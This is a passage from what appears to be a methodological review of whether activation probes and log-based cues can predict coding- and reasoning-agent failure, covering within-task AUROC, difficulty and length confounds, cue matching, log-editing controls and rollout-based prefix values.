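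These within-task figures cover only tasks with both a success and a failure, since other tasks supply no same-task pairs. Such tasks made up 22 to 41 per cent of the total, depending on the dataset. The average also gives more weight to tasks with balanced outcomes. A task with five successes and five failures contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine successes and one failure contributes 9.

### Do activations do better?

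The activation probes that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained on the runs of Silva and colleagues had the same problem. Their within-task AUROC, averaged over the layers and turns tested, was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for multiple tests, one combination of layer and turn remained significant for Qwen3.6, with an AUROC of 0.551, and none remained significant for Laguna.

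The method itself worked. A feature that contained the outcome scored 1.000, and noise scored about 0.5. Probes could also identify the repository a task came from, in some cases perfectly, so the activations had plenty of information about the task.

With 142 mixed-outcome tasks, the Laguna test had an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of about 0.554. The researchers describe values at or above that level as ruled out. That is slightly too strong, because the test would miss a true AUROC of 0.554 one time in five, and the correction for multiple tests makes a miss more likely. An early within-task AUROC of 0.65 or 0.70 would still be very hard to reconcile with these data, though 0.53 would not be.

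A better objection is that these probes learned from runs of many tasks together, where the easiest way to lower the training error is to recognise hard tasks. They may therefore have missed a weaker signal that separates attempts at the same task. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested this on 147,002 coding-agent runs by training predictors directly on pairs of attempts at the same task. They cut each run after 20,000 tokens. By then, the agent had tested code in 88 per cent of the runs in their main dataset and edited code in 33 per cent. A linear model of the agent's actions had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 (95 per cent interval 0.49 to 0.51). A small language model fine-tuned on the task description and recent messages also scored 0.50 (0.48 to 0.51).

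This answers the objection for predictors based on the log, but not for those based on activations, which Srinivasan and colleagues didn't use. Their study also isn't fully independent of the one by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, since it shares an author and uses the same 67,074 OpenHands runs as its main dataset. A natural next experiment would be to train an activation probe on same-task pairs of coding-agent runs, using data that are already public.

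Some information about the run is available early. Within-task scores rose as runs went on in the SWE-agent data, and failures were easier to predict for weaker models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between capability and within-task AUROC. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only an association. One explanation may be that weak agents make visible blunders, while strong agents make mistakes that look like competent work.

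Early signals can predict how a particular attempt will end, not just which tasks the model tends to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence at every step, and rewarded it when the confidence matched the run's outcome. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the form of the reward. Within-task AUROC didn't detectably improve, so the model had mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. But on the text games of TextWorld, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step (95 per cent interval 0.107 to 0.428). All attempts at a game start from the same text, so the improvement must come from the first action, which the model chooses before it states its confidence. The TextWorld result comes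 from one training run, and the gain faded to zero over the full length of the games.

### Final outcomes and the next 25 steps

None of this refutes the horizon curves of Silva and colleagues, because the two studies predicted different things. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from turns 1 to 10, whereas Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the code k steps later. The median run has 52 steps, so a cut at turn 10 leaves about 42. At that distance, the pooled scores of Silva and colleagues on Verified were also close to chance. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence about horizons of 5 or 15 steps, where the curves of Silva and colleagues are highest.

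Their curves pool many tasks, however, so difficulty could account for part of any score on them. The same-task check also applies here, but it needs to control for how far each run has got. A prefix from step 40 is more likely to have working code than one from step 5 of the same task, so a probe could rank the two correctly just by detecting which is later. Hathidara avoids this with a depth-matched AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task only at the same step.

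For the horizon experiment, each pair would be two runs by the same model on the same task, cut at the same step. The code would pass k steps later in one run and fail in the other. Requiring the code to fail in both runs at the cut would also remove label persistence. The check can use the repeated attempts that Silva and colleagues already have, though each extra condition leaves fewer pairs.

### Reasoning models

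Researchers have also reported that activations predict whether a reasoning model will answer a maths problem correctly, sometimes from the first few tokens of its reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cites published AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95 and examines how much of this predictive performance could come from differences in problem difficulty.

The first analysis used 192,315 public answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each answer by how often the model's other answers to the same problem were correct. This proxy uses neither the reasoning nor the question, and for 92 per cent of the problems it is based on only one other answer. Its pooled AUROC was 0.873 on this data and 0.917 on 64 multiple-choice science questions, each answered 256 times by a Llama model. A probe may therefore score 0.87 on such data without detecting anything specific to the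 attempt it is scoring.

Bulut then reproduced the earliest published positive result, Joey David's AUROC of 0.84 from the first four tokens. David's data had only one answer per problem, so answers to the same problem could not be compared. Bulut used public data with 256 answers to each of 128 maths problems, all from a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model. A probe on the activations at the fourth token had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, in line with David's result. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.466 to 0.527. Within-problem scores were also indistinguishable from chance at the nine later points Bulut tested, up to token 512.

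The pooled score fell as well, from 0.849 at the fourth token to 0.678 at the eighth and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. A probe that tracked the progress of the reasoning should get better as the reasoning proceeds. Bulut's explanation is that the first tokens still echo the question, and the echo fades. (The activations came from a compressed copy of the model, whose top choice matched the recorded token 91 per cent of the time. That may have blurred some detail, but the copy was good enough to reproduce the pooled result.)

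A small signal remained after Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation, so that a probe could no longer use it to tell the problems apart, and trained a new probe. The new probe was at chance at token 4, reached 0.556 at token 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem showed that the early signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 at token 4.

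In the two problems with the highest scores, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the correct ones. In those failed answers, the model had skipped the reasoning and started to answer, which was visible almost immediately. In the third problem, failed and correct answers had similar lengths, so the score may reflect a difference in content. But that score, 0.78, is only slightly above 0.76, the best single-problem score Bulut got with shuffled labels, and the probe shared across problems tended to rank this problem's failed answers above its correct ones.

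These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect an average weighted by failures. A study that reports only one within-task average can miss a strong signal in a few tasks. Listing each task's score beside its score with shuffled labels would reveal it.

### What the positive studies held fixed

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict success from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generated any tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used weighted word counts of the question and 0.61 for one that used only the question's length. On programming problems, the probe for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model reached 0.91, compared with 0.86 for word counts.

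The study varied the question but kept the model and the method of choosing tokens fixed. Activations at the end of the prompt are identical across attempts at the same question, so any probe that reads them has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. The "failures" in the title are questions that a model tends to fail, and the researchers describe the signal as the model's own notion of difficulty.

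They make a good case that this notion is real and specific to the model. On competition problems with difficulty ratings from student results, the probe predicted a model's success better than the ratings did. But the probes got worse when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, possibly because more of the outcome is decided after the prompt at high effort. However, a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort.

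Comparing attempts at the same task can miss a plan, because it removes everything the attempts share. Suppose the date-parser agent always decides on a leap-year check as soon as it reads the bug report, then succeeds or fails depending on whether it mistypes a condition. The plan is present in all ten runs, so it can't separate the successes from the failures. A within-task AUROC of 0.5 would be correct even though the agent planned in every run.

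In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failure after each round of interaction, using three small models in a crafting game (TextCraft) and a simulated web shop (WebShop). On TextCraft, the AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 to 0.896 by the third round.

Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, but they computed AUROC over all tasks together and report no within-task score. With 100 TextCraft tasks and eight runs of each, pairs of runs from the same task make up at most 1 per cent of all pairs. For the 200 WebShop tasks, they make up at most 0.5 per cent.

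Their comparison with behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because the activations encode the task and the behavioural features don't describe it. Those features were token probabilities, message lengths and error counts, and a predictor based on them was barely better than chance in the first round. They conclude that internal states reveal failure before behaviour does, but a predictor given the task description would have been a fairer comparison.

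Ruan and colleagues stopped runs that their probes predicted would fail, aiming to keep 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. In the best case, this saved 60.2 per cent of the generated tokens. This saving, too, may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks rather than differences between runs of the same task. On the two Django tasks, a rule that never attempts the hard one also keeps nine of the ten successes and avoids half of the runs, without using any information from the runs themselves.

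The claim may still be partly right. Their models are small, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the most information about individual runs in weak agents. The rise on WebShop also suggests that the probe picks up something that was not evident from the task description. But by the third round the agent has seen search results, which may show that an item is hard to find. The researchers have four or eight runs of every task, so they could compute the within-task score without new runs.

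The answer would affect how the probe can be used. In replays of recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared ways to allocate a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 tasks when tasks were chosen by their estimated chance of success per token, compared with 53 when they were taken in turn. In a similar test with Laguna, adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns did not improve results. They estimate that such a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to help.

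Srinivasan and colleagues found a subtler version of the same effect when they used a predictor to choose which runs to restart. Restarting the runs it scored lowest solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting runs at random. When they split the gain in the same way as AUROC, about 1.75 points came from which tasks' runs it stopped, and only about 0.24 from which attempts it stopped within a task, so most of the gain doesn't show that the predictor can spot the bad runs of a given task. Leaving the runs alone solved more tasks than either policy.

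### When there is only one run per task

With one run per task, there are no same-task pairs, so w is 0 and the pooled AUROC only compares runs of different tasks. The fallback is to start with a question-only baseline, which predicts the outcome from what is known before the first token. A second predictor uses the same information plus activations or other signals from the run. If it does better than the baseline on new tasks, those signals add information about the outcome.

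Bulut ran a preregistered test of this kind, with the analysis fixed before anyone saw the test results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each attempted 89 maths problems. The baseline predictor used the problem's rated difficulty, its topic, simple counts from its text and which model was used. The second predictor added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as how uncertain the model was and how much its activations changed between consecutive tokens. On the 33 test runs, AUROC was 0.83 for the baseline and 0.85 for the second predictor, a gain of 0.026 (95 per cent interval −0.054 to +0.167).

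The test detected no gain, but it was unlikely to detect a moderate one. The baseline score plus the top of the interval would be almost perfect. The baseline also ranked all of Gemma's test runs correctly, so the early signals could help only on the 17 Ministral runs. The test also relied on a few summary numbers, which may leave out information that a probe on the full activations would find. The within-problem result on the R1 data is much stronger evidence.

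A positive result from this design would also be hard to interpret, because the baseline may measure difficulty badly. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, simple features of the bug report predicted success with a pooled AUROC of about 0.57, while the success rate in a task's other attempts gave 0.97. Any signal that measures difficulty better than those features will beat such a baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes beat word counts by 0.20 on maths problems, and none of that gain can come from information about the run, because the probes were applied before it began.

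One better baseline is the kind of probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, on activations at the end of the prompt. Bulut names it as a stronger control than the text features in the preregistered test. Another baseline is the success rate of other models on the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the success rates of Laguna and Qwen3.6 across the 500 tasks that both attempted, so published results for one model can stand in for repeated attempts by another. The DeepSeek-R1 result suggests that even one more attempt per task, if the budget allows it, will greatly improve the baseline.

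A question-only baseline can't fully control for difficulty, because an agent learns more about the task as it works. By step 20, the date-parser agent may have opened the validation function and found that it is only twelve lines long. Its activations would then predict success better than the bug report or the activations at the end of the prompt did. That improvement can come from the task's difficulty, since every other attempt that opened the file would have found the same twelve lines.

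## Account for what the run so far already shows

Two attempts at the same bug start from the same bug report but soon diverge. By step 20, one agent fixing a date parser may have run the same failing command five times, while another has cut the number of failing tests from five to one. A probe could rank the second attempt higher without detecting a plan, because anyone skimming the two logs could see that it is going better.

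Cues like these do reach the activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recovered run length from the activations with an R² of up to 0.98. Ruan and colleagues found that adding five behavioural measurements to their activation probes did not improve them, apparently because the activations already contained whatever those measurements could contribute. The test for a probe is therefore whether it predicts more than a script could by counting things in the log.

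### Repetition

An agent that keeps repeating a failed action uses up its steps and learns nothing new. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, lists three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row as a sign of a loop. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts every execution of a step after the second as a repetition. Its agent repeated itself in 44 of 134 ALFWorld tasks and failed 30 of the 44. On MapReader, a text game, it repeated itself in 64 of 100 tasks and failed 61 of the 64. Runs with repetition almost always failed on MapReader, but about a third of them succeeded on ALFWorld.

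Counting repeated commands alone is a poor way to detect a stalled coding agent, because a careful agent reruns the same tests after every edit. The stall detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) looks for a repeated command that produces the same failure. This check is easy to compute from a log and doesn't penalise an agent whose test results are changing.

Simple rules still make mistakes in both directions. *CURA* (2026), which studies agents that operate desktop software, tested a rule based on recurring sequences of three actions. The rule agreed with a human reviewer on 12 of 15 long runs, but it flagged legitimate work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating any sequence. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) therefore has a language model read a digest of the last 24 actions and judge whether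 the failures are changing or the agent is in a dead end. An activation probe may pick up the same kind of loop, so it can outperform a repetition count and still be detecting repetition.

### Test results and errors

A run with one failing test usually has less work left than a run with five. This cue has two versions. The count in the agent's latest test output is part of the prefix, so a script can extract it. The count from the benchmark's hidden tests requires replaying the run, and the model can only infer it from the code. Both are worth recording, since a probe could be detecting either.

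*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) makes errors easier to count by encoding 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents with 13 symbols that combine each action with its result. A clean edit, an edit that causes a syntax error, a passing test run and a failing one all get different symbols. On one Django task, two agents took 37 and 36 steps. The first made a single edit and solved the task, while the second produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Across the dataset, agents that read more before editing and tested more afterwards succeeded more often. But the runs of each task came from different agents, so this pattern partly reflects how good the agents are rather than how well each attempt is going.

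In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) compared several cues in 44 runs by one Qwen model. Runs with many tool errors failed 77 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the rest. A count of words such as "but", "wait" and "however" in the agent's reasoning separated the runs much better. Runs with a high count failed 90 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the rest. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, and the count partly measures how much the agent writes. Still, a list of cues that covers only commands and errors would leave out the count of these words.

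*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that the decisive error occurred at a median of step 7 in 1,184 failed coding-agent runs. In such runs, the prefix given to a probe at step 20 often already contains the error, even if neither the agent nor a monitor has noticed it.

### How strong the cues are

Visible cues barely predict success at the start of a run, but they predict it better as the run goes on. In the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that reached at least ten turns, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' behavioural predictor had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 at turn 1 and 0.598 at turn 10. At turn 10, the AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest of the three Llama models and 0.569 for the largest.

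Srinivasan and colleagues' OpenHands runs used a much stronger model. In those runs, counts of repeated commands, errors, edits and tests predicted success at chance level at 20,000 tokens. Their score rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23 per cent of the runs were still going. Even the overlap between the agent's final edits and the reference fix, which can be measured only after the run ends, reached 0.62.

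A probe with a within-task AUROC of 0.60 at turn 10 would therefore be no better than a script on the SWE-agent runs, but it would be a real improvement over a script on the OpenHands runs. The comparison has to use the same runs at the same turn.

### Length

When one agent works on many tasks, long runs fail more often than short ones, partly because hard tasks take longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that when different agents attempt the same task, long runs fail less often than short ones. Neither comparison holds both the agent and the task constant.

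Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fixed both. Their length baseline uses three features: the position in tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns. On Laguna's runs, the baseline had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe on 2,048-dimensional activations at every point they tested, by 0.071 at turn 1, 0.093 at turn 3, 0.055 at turn 5 and 0.029 at turn 10. The baseline's within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503.

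At turn 1, all runs have the same number of turns, so the baseline can only use the token position, much of which is probably the length of the bug report. This would explain why the baseline ranks tasks well but hardly ranks attempts at the same task at all. The activations may still contain the length cue despite the probe's lower score, because a probe with 2,048 weights can easily overfit a few hundred tasks.

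The choice of checkpoints can also leak a run's final length into a study. If every run is cut a quarter of the way through, an 80-step run is cut at step 20 and a 40-step run at step 10, so the final length can be worked out from the length of the prefix. No monitor could have that information while the agent is working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on Automata, the published monitor. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25 per cent checkpoint but 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. Cutting at a fixed number of turns or tokens avoids the leak.

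Even a probe trained to find the step where a run goes wrong may do no better than a guess based on length. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong answers to maths problems by two Qwen3 models. They sampled continuations from many points in each answer to find the step after which the model almost never recovered. That step tends to come late, at a median of 70 per cent of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model. Their length rule picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the answer, so at 75 per cent it would pick step 15 of 20.

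A probe trained to find the step used the activations of the whole answer. On 2,289 new cases from the 4-billion-parameter model, it did not beat the length rule in any of the ten training runs, counting a prediction as correct if it fell within two steps of the right one. An average of five probes did beat the rule in one of two training set-ups, so the activations may contain information beyond length. The labels were noisy because they came from only a few sampled continuations per step, and this may have hidden a better result. The length rule also needs the finished answer, so it is a baseline for locating errors afterwards and can't be used to monitor the model as it writes.

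### Removing the step number

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports some of the highest scores for predicting an agent's failure. Its probes used Qwen2.5-7B's activations on ALFWorld to predict failure three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989, and 0.88 to 0.91 on newly collected runs. To rule out that the probes were only detecting how far along the run was, the researchers removed the step number from the activations by linear regression. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher at every layer.

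The regression fits a straight line to each entry of the activation vector as a function of the step number, then subtracts the line. This removes only the part that rises or falls steadily. Take an invented entry that is 0 until step 40 and switches to 1 at step 50:

| Step | Entry | Straight-line fit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
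| 40 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last column has zero correlation with the step number, but any threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 still picks out step 50. An ALFWorld agent typically fails by running out of steps, so if only failing runs reach step 50, a linear probe on the remainder would still identify those runs perfectly.

Removing every trace of the step number would still leave other cues. Two runs at step 30 can differ in how often the agent has repeated itself, how many invalid commands it has issued, how much text it has read and whether it has found the object it needs. The task is another cue, and the probes could identify it with 83.4 per cent balanced accuracy. *Goal-Drift Probes* also found that different kinds of failure lie along nearly the same direction in activation space, with cosines of at least 0.79. It interprets this as a single "about-to-fail" axis,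 but an axis for "has been stuck for a while" would look the same.

The study's probes did far better than a behavioural baseline, so a simple cue may not be enough to explain the score. But the point three steps before failure can only be identified once the run is over, and the result depends on which points in successful runs it is compared with. Comparing two attempts at the same task at the same step would rule out step number as a cue, even if its effect is nonlinear. If the score stayed near 0.94 in that comparison, repetition and progress would be the main cues left to check.

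### Early commitment

Some agents settle on one approach early and stick to it. This makes the rest of the run more predictable, and helps or hurts depending on whether the approach is right. In a coding log, the signs are an early first edit, few files read beforehand, and later edits that stay in the same function. The model's activations can reflect this pattern merely because the recent text is all about one function.

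Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for commitment in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. The model answered each of 100 questions ten times by searching for documents. For each question, Mehta and Datta took the activation at the end of a given step in every run and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. High similarity means the runs have reached much the same internal state. When a question's runs were more similar at step 4, they tended to vary less in the number of steps they went on to take (r = −0.35).

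Most of this correlation comes from the text, though it looks like a sign that the model has reached a decision. Runs that had retrieved similar documents also had similar activations and similar lengths. Word overlap between the retrieved documents (r = −0.63) predicted the variation better than the activations did. After controlling for word overlap, the correlation for the activations was 0.09 and no longer significant.

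The signal also could not separate good commitments from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the model usually got right and 0.932 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference well within chance. Mehta and Datta say that they measured stability, not correctness, and that their data cannot show whether any commitment was premature. A commitment signal can therefore predict success or failure, depending on whether first approaches in the dataset are mostly right or mostly wrong, but it would not show which step comes next.

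### Start with a model that has only the cues

The first control is to predict the outcome from the cues alone. The cue-only model gets data from the log up to the checkpoint, including the current test status, repeated failures, invalid actions, tokens so far and the step of the first edit. A second model gets the same data plus the activations, and the researcher measures how much better it predicts outcomes on new tasks, as with the question-only baseline.

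*Conditional probing* (2021) gives the formula. Write B for the cues, φ for the activations, Y for the outcome and H for the log loss, which is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to what actually happened):

gain from activations = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ)

The cue-only model has the same form as the model that uses both cues and activations, but gets zeros in place of the activations. Comparing these two models differs from training a probe on activations alone and comparing its score with that of the cues. Suppose the log loss is 0.60 for the cues, 0.62 for the activations and 0.55 for both together (invented figures). The activations alone predict slightly worse than the cues, but adding them to the cues gives a conditional gain of 0.05, so they do contain something new. A probe can also beat the cues without adding anything new, by measuring the same things more precisely.

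Both models should also receive the task's success rate in other attempts, or learn only from pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the gain doesn't reflect differences in task difficulty.

Comparing a probe with a weak cue-only model exaggerates the probe's advantage. Subhnil and colleagues predicted whether a maths answer was right from eleven features of its text, such as how often the model backtracks. With a flexible classifier, these features scored 0.78 and 0.77 for the two language models, compared with 0.81 for the activation probe. A logistic regression on the same features did worse, so a study that used only that version would have overstated the probe's lead. They had decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if it beat the best text baseline by 0.05. The probe didn't reach that margin, although adding its score to the text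 features improved the prediction.

Ruan and colleagues found a much larger gap. With a target of keeping 95 per cent of successful runs, their activation probe saved 41.6 per cent of the tokens in one setting, while the behavioural model saved 9.9 per cent. But none of the five behavioural features counted repeated actions or measured progress. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives better evidence for activations, which detected failures in customer-service and calculator agents better than transcript length and text embeddings did once the test set was large enough. Embeddings capture much more of the text than five counts do, though they may still miss a repeated command or a falling number of test failures.

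### Match runs on their cues

Matching asks the same question without relying on a model of how the cues combine. It compares only pairs of attempts with the same task, step, test status and amount of repetition. Here is an invented example with eight attempts at the date-parser bug, all cut at step 20:

| Attempt | Failing tests | Repeated failures | Probe's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
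| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | success |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | success |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | success |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | failure |
| E | 5 | 4 | 0.3 | success |
| F | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | failure |
| G | 5 | 4 | 0.3 | failure |
| H | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | failure |

Four successes and four failures make 16 pairs of a success and a failure. The probe correctly ranks A, B and C above F, G and H, which gives nine correct pairs, and wrongly ranks E below D. The other six pairs have matching cues. Of the three that compare A, B and C with D, one is right, one is tied and one is wrong, which scores 1.5 out of 3. The three that compare E with F, G and H also score 1.5 out of 3. The probe therefore scores 12 out of 16, a within-task AUROC of 0.75.

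On the matched pairs alone, the probe gets 3 out of 6, which is chance. On the full set, it does no better than a script that scores every run with one failing test above every run with five. Both get 0.75, the script with nine pairs right, one wrong and six tied.

Suppose the probe had given D a score of 0.6 and F, G and H scores below 0.3. It would then rank all six matched pairs correctly, and the overall AUROC would rise to 15/16, or 0.94. This would be evidence that its scores reflect information beyond the two cues. The next step would be to look for a third cue that separates D from A, B and C. For example, D's one failing test may be harder.

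Exact matching quickly discards data. Here it kept only six of the 16 pairs, even with just two cues that took two values each. With more cues, a practical alternative is to match attempts that have nearly equal probabilities of success under the cue-only model. This keeps more pairs, but the result again depends on how good that model is.

### Edit the log but not the code

Matching can't rule out a cue that nobody thought to measure. Editing a cue shows directly whether the probe responds to it. The experimenter stops the run at step 20, saves the sandbox and its code, changes one thing in the text and runs the model over the edited prefix.

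*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small models repeat calls that have just failed, and its design carries over well. It fixes a failing tool call and varies only what comes back: the real error message, a false report of success, a neutral acknowledgement, or a description of the problem that leaves out the call itself. It builds the false success message from the call's own arguments, because the model could react to a generic message that didn't fit the call.

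Some cues are much safer to edit than others. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that changing the log while holding the environment fixed measures the effect of what the agent is shown. If the original error also damaged something, cleaning up the log but leaving the damage creates a combination that would never occur in a real run. For the date-parser agent, replacing "5 failed" with "5 passed" would create this problem, since the code would still be broken. Replacing four of five identical attempts to open a nonexistent file would not, because those attempts changed nothing. Repetition is therefore a better cue to edit than test status. To test the effect of actually improving the code, the experimenter has to branch the run before the code edit and let both the code and the log change.

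Any edit disturbs the activations a little. *Latent Undertow* found that an ordinary typo rotated a probe's readout direction by 43 to 56 degrees at the altered token, and that the effect fell below 15 per cent within about ten tokens. The probe should therefore read a token well after the edit, and a sham edit should change a similar amount of text without touching the cue. The replacement text should be as long as the original, or the edit will change run length as well as repetition.

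Mehta and Datta's prompt experiment shows why a sham control matters. They added an instruction to commit to one strategy at step 3, and in another condition a neutral text of the same length. At step 4, the similarity between runs was 0.922 with neither addition, 0.979 with the neutral text and 0.995 with the instruction, so most of the increase occurred without any instruction to commit. But the neutral text made the runs' lengths slightly more variable instead of less.

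If the probe's score doesn't change when the repetition is removed, the probe is probably not relying on it. A change in the score is harder to interpret. The probe may be detecting the repetition itself, or the model's plan may have changed because the loop is gone. The experimenter can let the agent continue with and without the repetition and see whether its behaviour differs, but this would not show whether the probe had detected the repetition or the plan.

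### Give another model the same text

The last control tests whether the information is available only from the acting model's activations. A second model reads the same prefix, and the researcher trains a probe on the second model's activations to predict how the acting model's run will end. If this probe does equally well, the acting model's activations contain nothing about the outcome that a reader couldn't get from the text.

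Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this control on question answering with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes on a model's own activations predicted its correctness about as well as probes on another model's activations, for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on maths. This may not rule out private information, because the models tended to get the same questions right, about 80 per cent of the time on factual questions. A probe on the other model's activations could be predicting that model's own success, which would usually be a good guess about the first model's.

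So Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes, because a probe trained on such questions could learn to predict the opposite of the other model's result. The model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but none on maths. Whether a model remembers a fact is plausibly harder for another model to detect than whether it can do a calculation.

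For agents, comparing attempts at the same task removes the shared difficulty that hid the difference, because the second model's overall chance of completing the task is the same for every attempt. The second model may still represent how well it could finish from each prefix, so a stricter test would use prefixes from which only one of the models succeeds. The second model should also be good at interpreting the text. The 0.6-billion-parameter model of Srinivasan and colleagues scored 0.50 on the text, which is easy for an activation probe to beat. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has two useful versions of this control for a system that answers questions about a model's behaviour: a more capable model that gets only the transcript, and a larger model trained on the same examples as the system under test.

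If the acting model predicts better than another model given the same log, that doesn't show it has a plan, because the advantage may come from a signal of its own uncertainty about the date library. Equal performance doesn't rule out a plan either, since two competent models may both predict from the log that the next edit will be a leap-year check.

### When a plan produced the cue

All of these controls can also remove the effects of planning. Suppose one date-parser agent works out the leap-year problem at step 5, goes straight to the right function and has one failing test left by step 20. Another agent has no idea what is wrong and still has five failing tests at that point. Matching runs on test status discards this difference, which the plan caused, so the probe's score may fall to chance even though one of the agents was planning.

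Statisticians distinguish a confounder, which influences both the predictor and the outcome, from a consequence of the predictor, which usually should not be controlled for. Mehta and Datta's table of baselines lists the total number of steps and the accuracy of the answers as consequences rather than rival explanations. In a coding run, the same cue can be either. Having few failing tests may result from a plan or from a lucky first edit, and it is often impossible to tell which from the log unless the agent wrote its plan down.

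A study should report the score before and after each control. A fall to chance could mean that the probe only detects the cues, or that the model has a plan that works through them.

Reading the activations earlier helps separate planning from cues in the run so far. At step 5, neither agent has edited the code or repeated anything, so the later difference in test status can't be in the prefix yet. A probe that separates the two attempts at that point has to use something else. However, early probes on coding agents have so far been close to chance at ranking attempts at the same task.

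## Measure how promising the position is

Researchers can measure how promising a position is by letting the model continue from it many times and counting how often it succeeds. This success rate estimates the value of the prefix. The log's appearance can mislead, since it may look tidy when the run is already lost or messy when the agent is one edit away from a fix. The value limits how well any probe can predict success at that point. Even a probe that reached this limit would not be evidence of a plan, because it might only be detecting how promising the position is.

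### Freeze the run and continue it 32 times

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of a coding agent's prefix as

V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, π, B − t)

Here h_t is everything in the context after t steps, π is the agent (the model, its program and its sampling settings), and B is the limit on steps. The value starts at t = 0 as the agent's success rate on the task and is 1 or 0 by the end of the run.

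To estimate the value V at step t, Shen and colleagues start a fresh container and re-execute the recorded commands, checking after each one that the output and the changed files match the recording. They then give the agent only the recorded messages and let it continue with the remaining steps and a new random seed. They grade the result with the benchmark's tests. If S of K continuations succeed, the estimate is S/K, with a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K).

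Suppose 24 of 32 continuations from step 20 of the date-parser run succeed. The estimate is 0.75 and its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 32), or about 0.08, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.87. Halving the error would take four times as many continuations. The error on the difference between two such estimates is about 0.11, so 32 continuations each can establish a gap of 0.3 but not one of 0.1. (The formula gives an error of zero when no continuation succeeds, which is misleading. Shen and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which put the upper limit for 0 out of 32 at about 0.11.)

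*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses the same estimate for question answering and notes that it is unbiased but specific to the model that produced the samples. A stronger model, or the same model at a different temperature, may have a different chance of success from the same prefix.

Some runs can't be reproduced. Shen and colleagues tried to replay 94, and 70 matched the recording exactly. Most of the others printed something that changes every time, such as a random token, and the researchers dropped them.

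### A run can be lost before anything looks wrong

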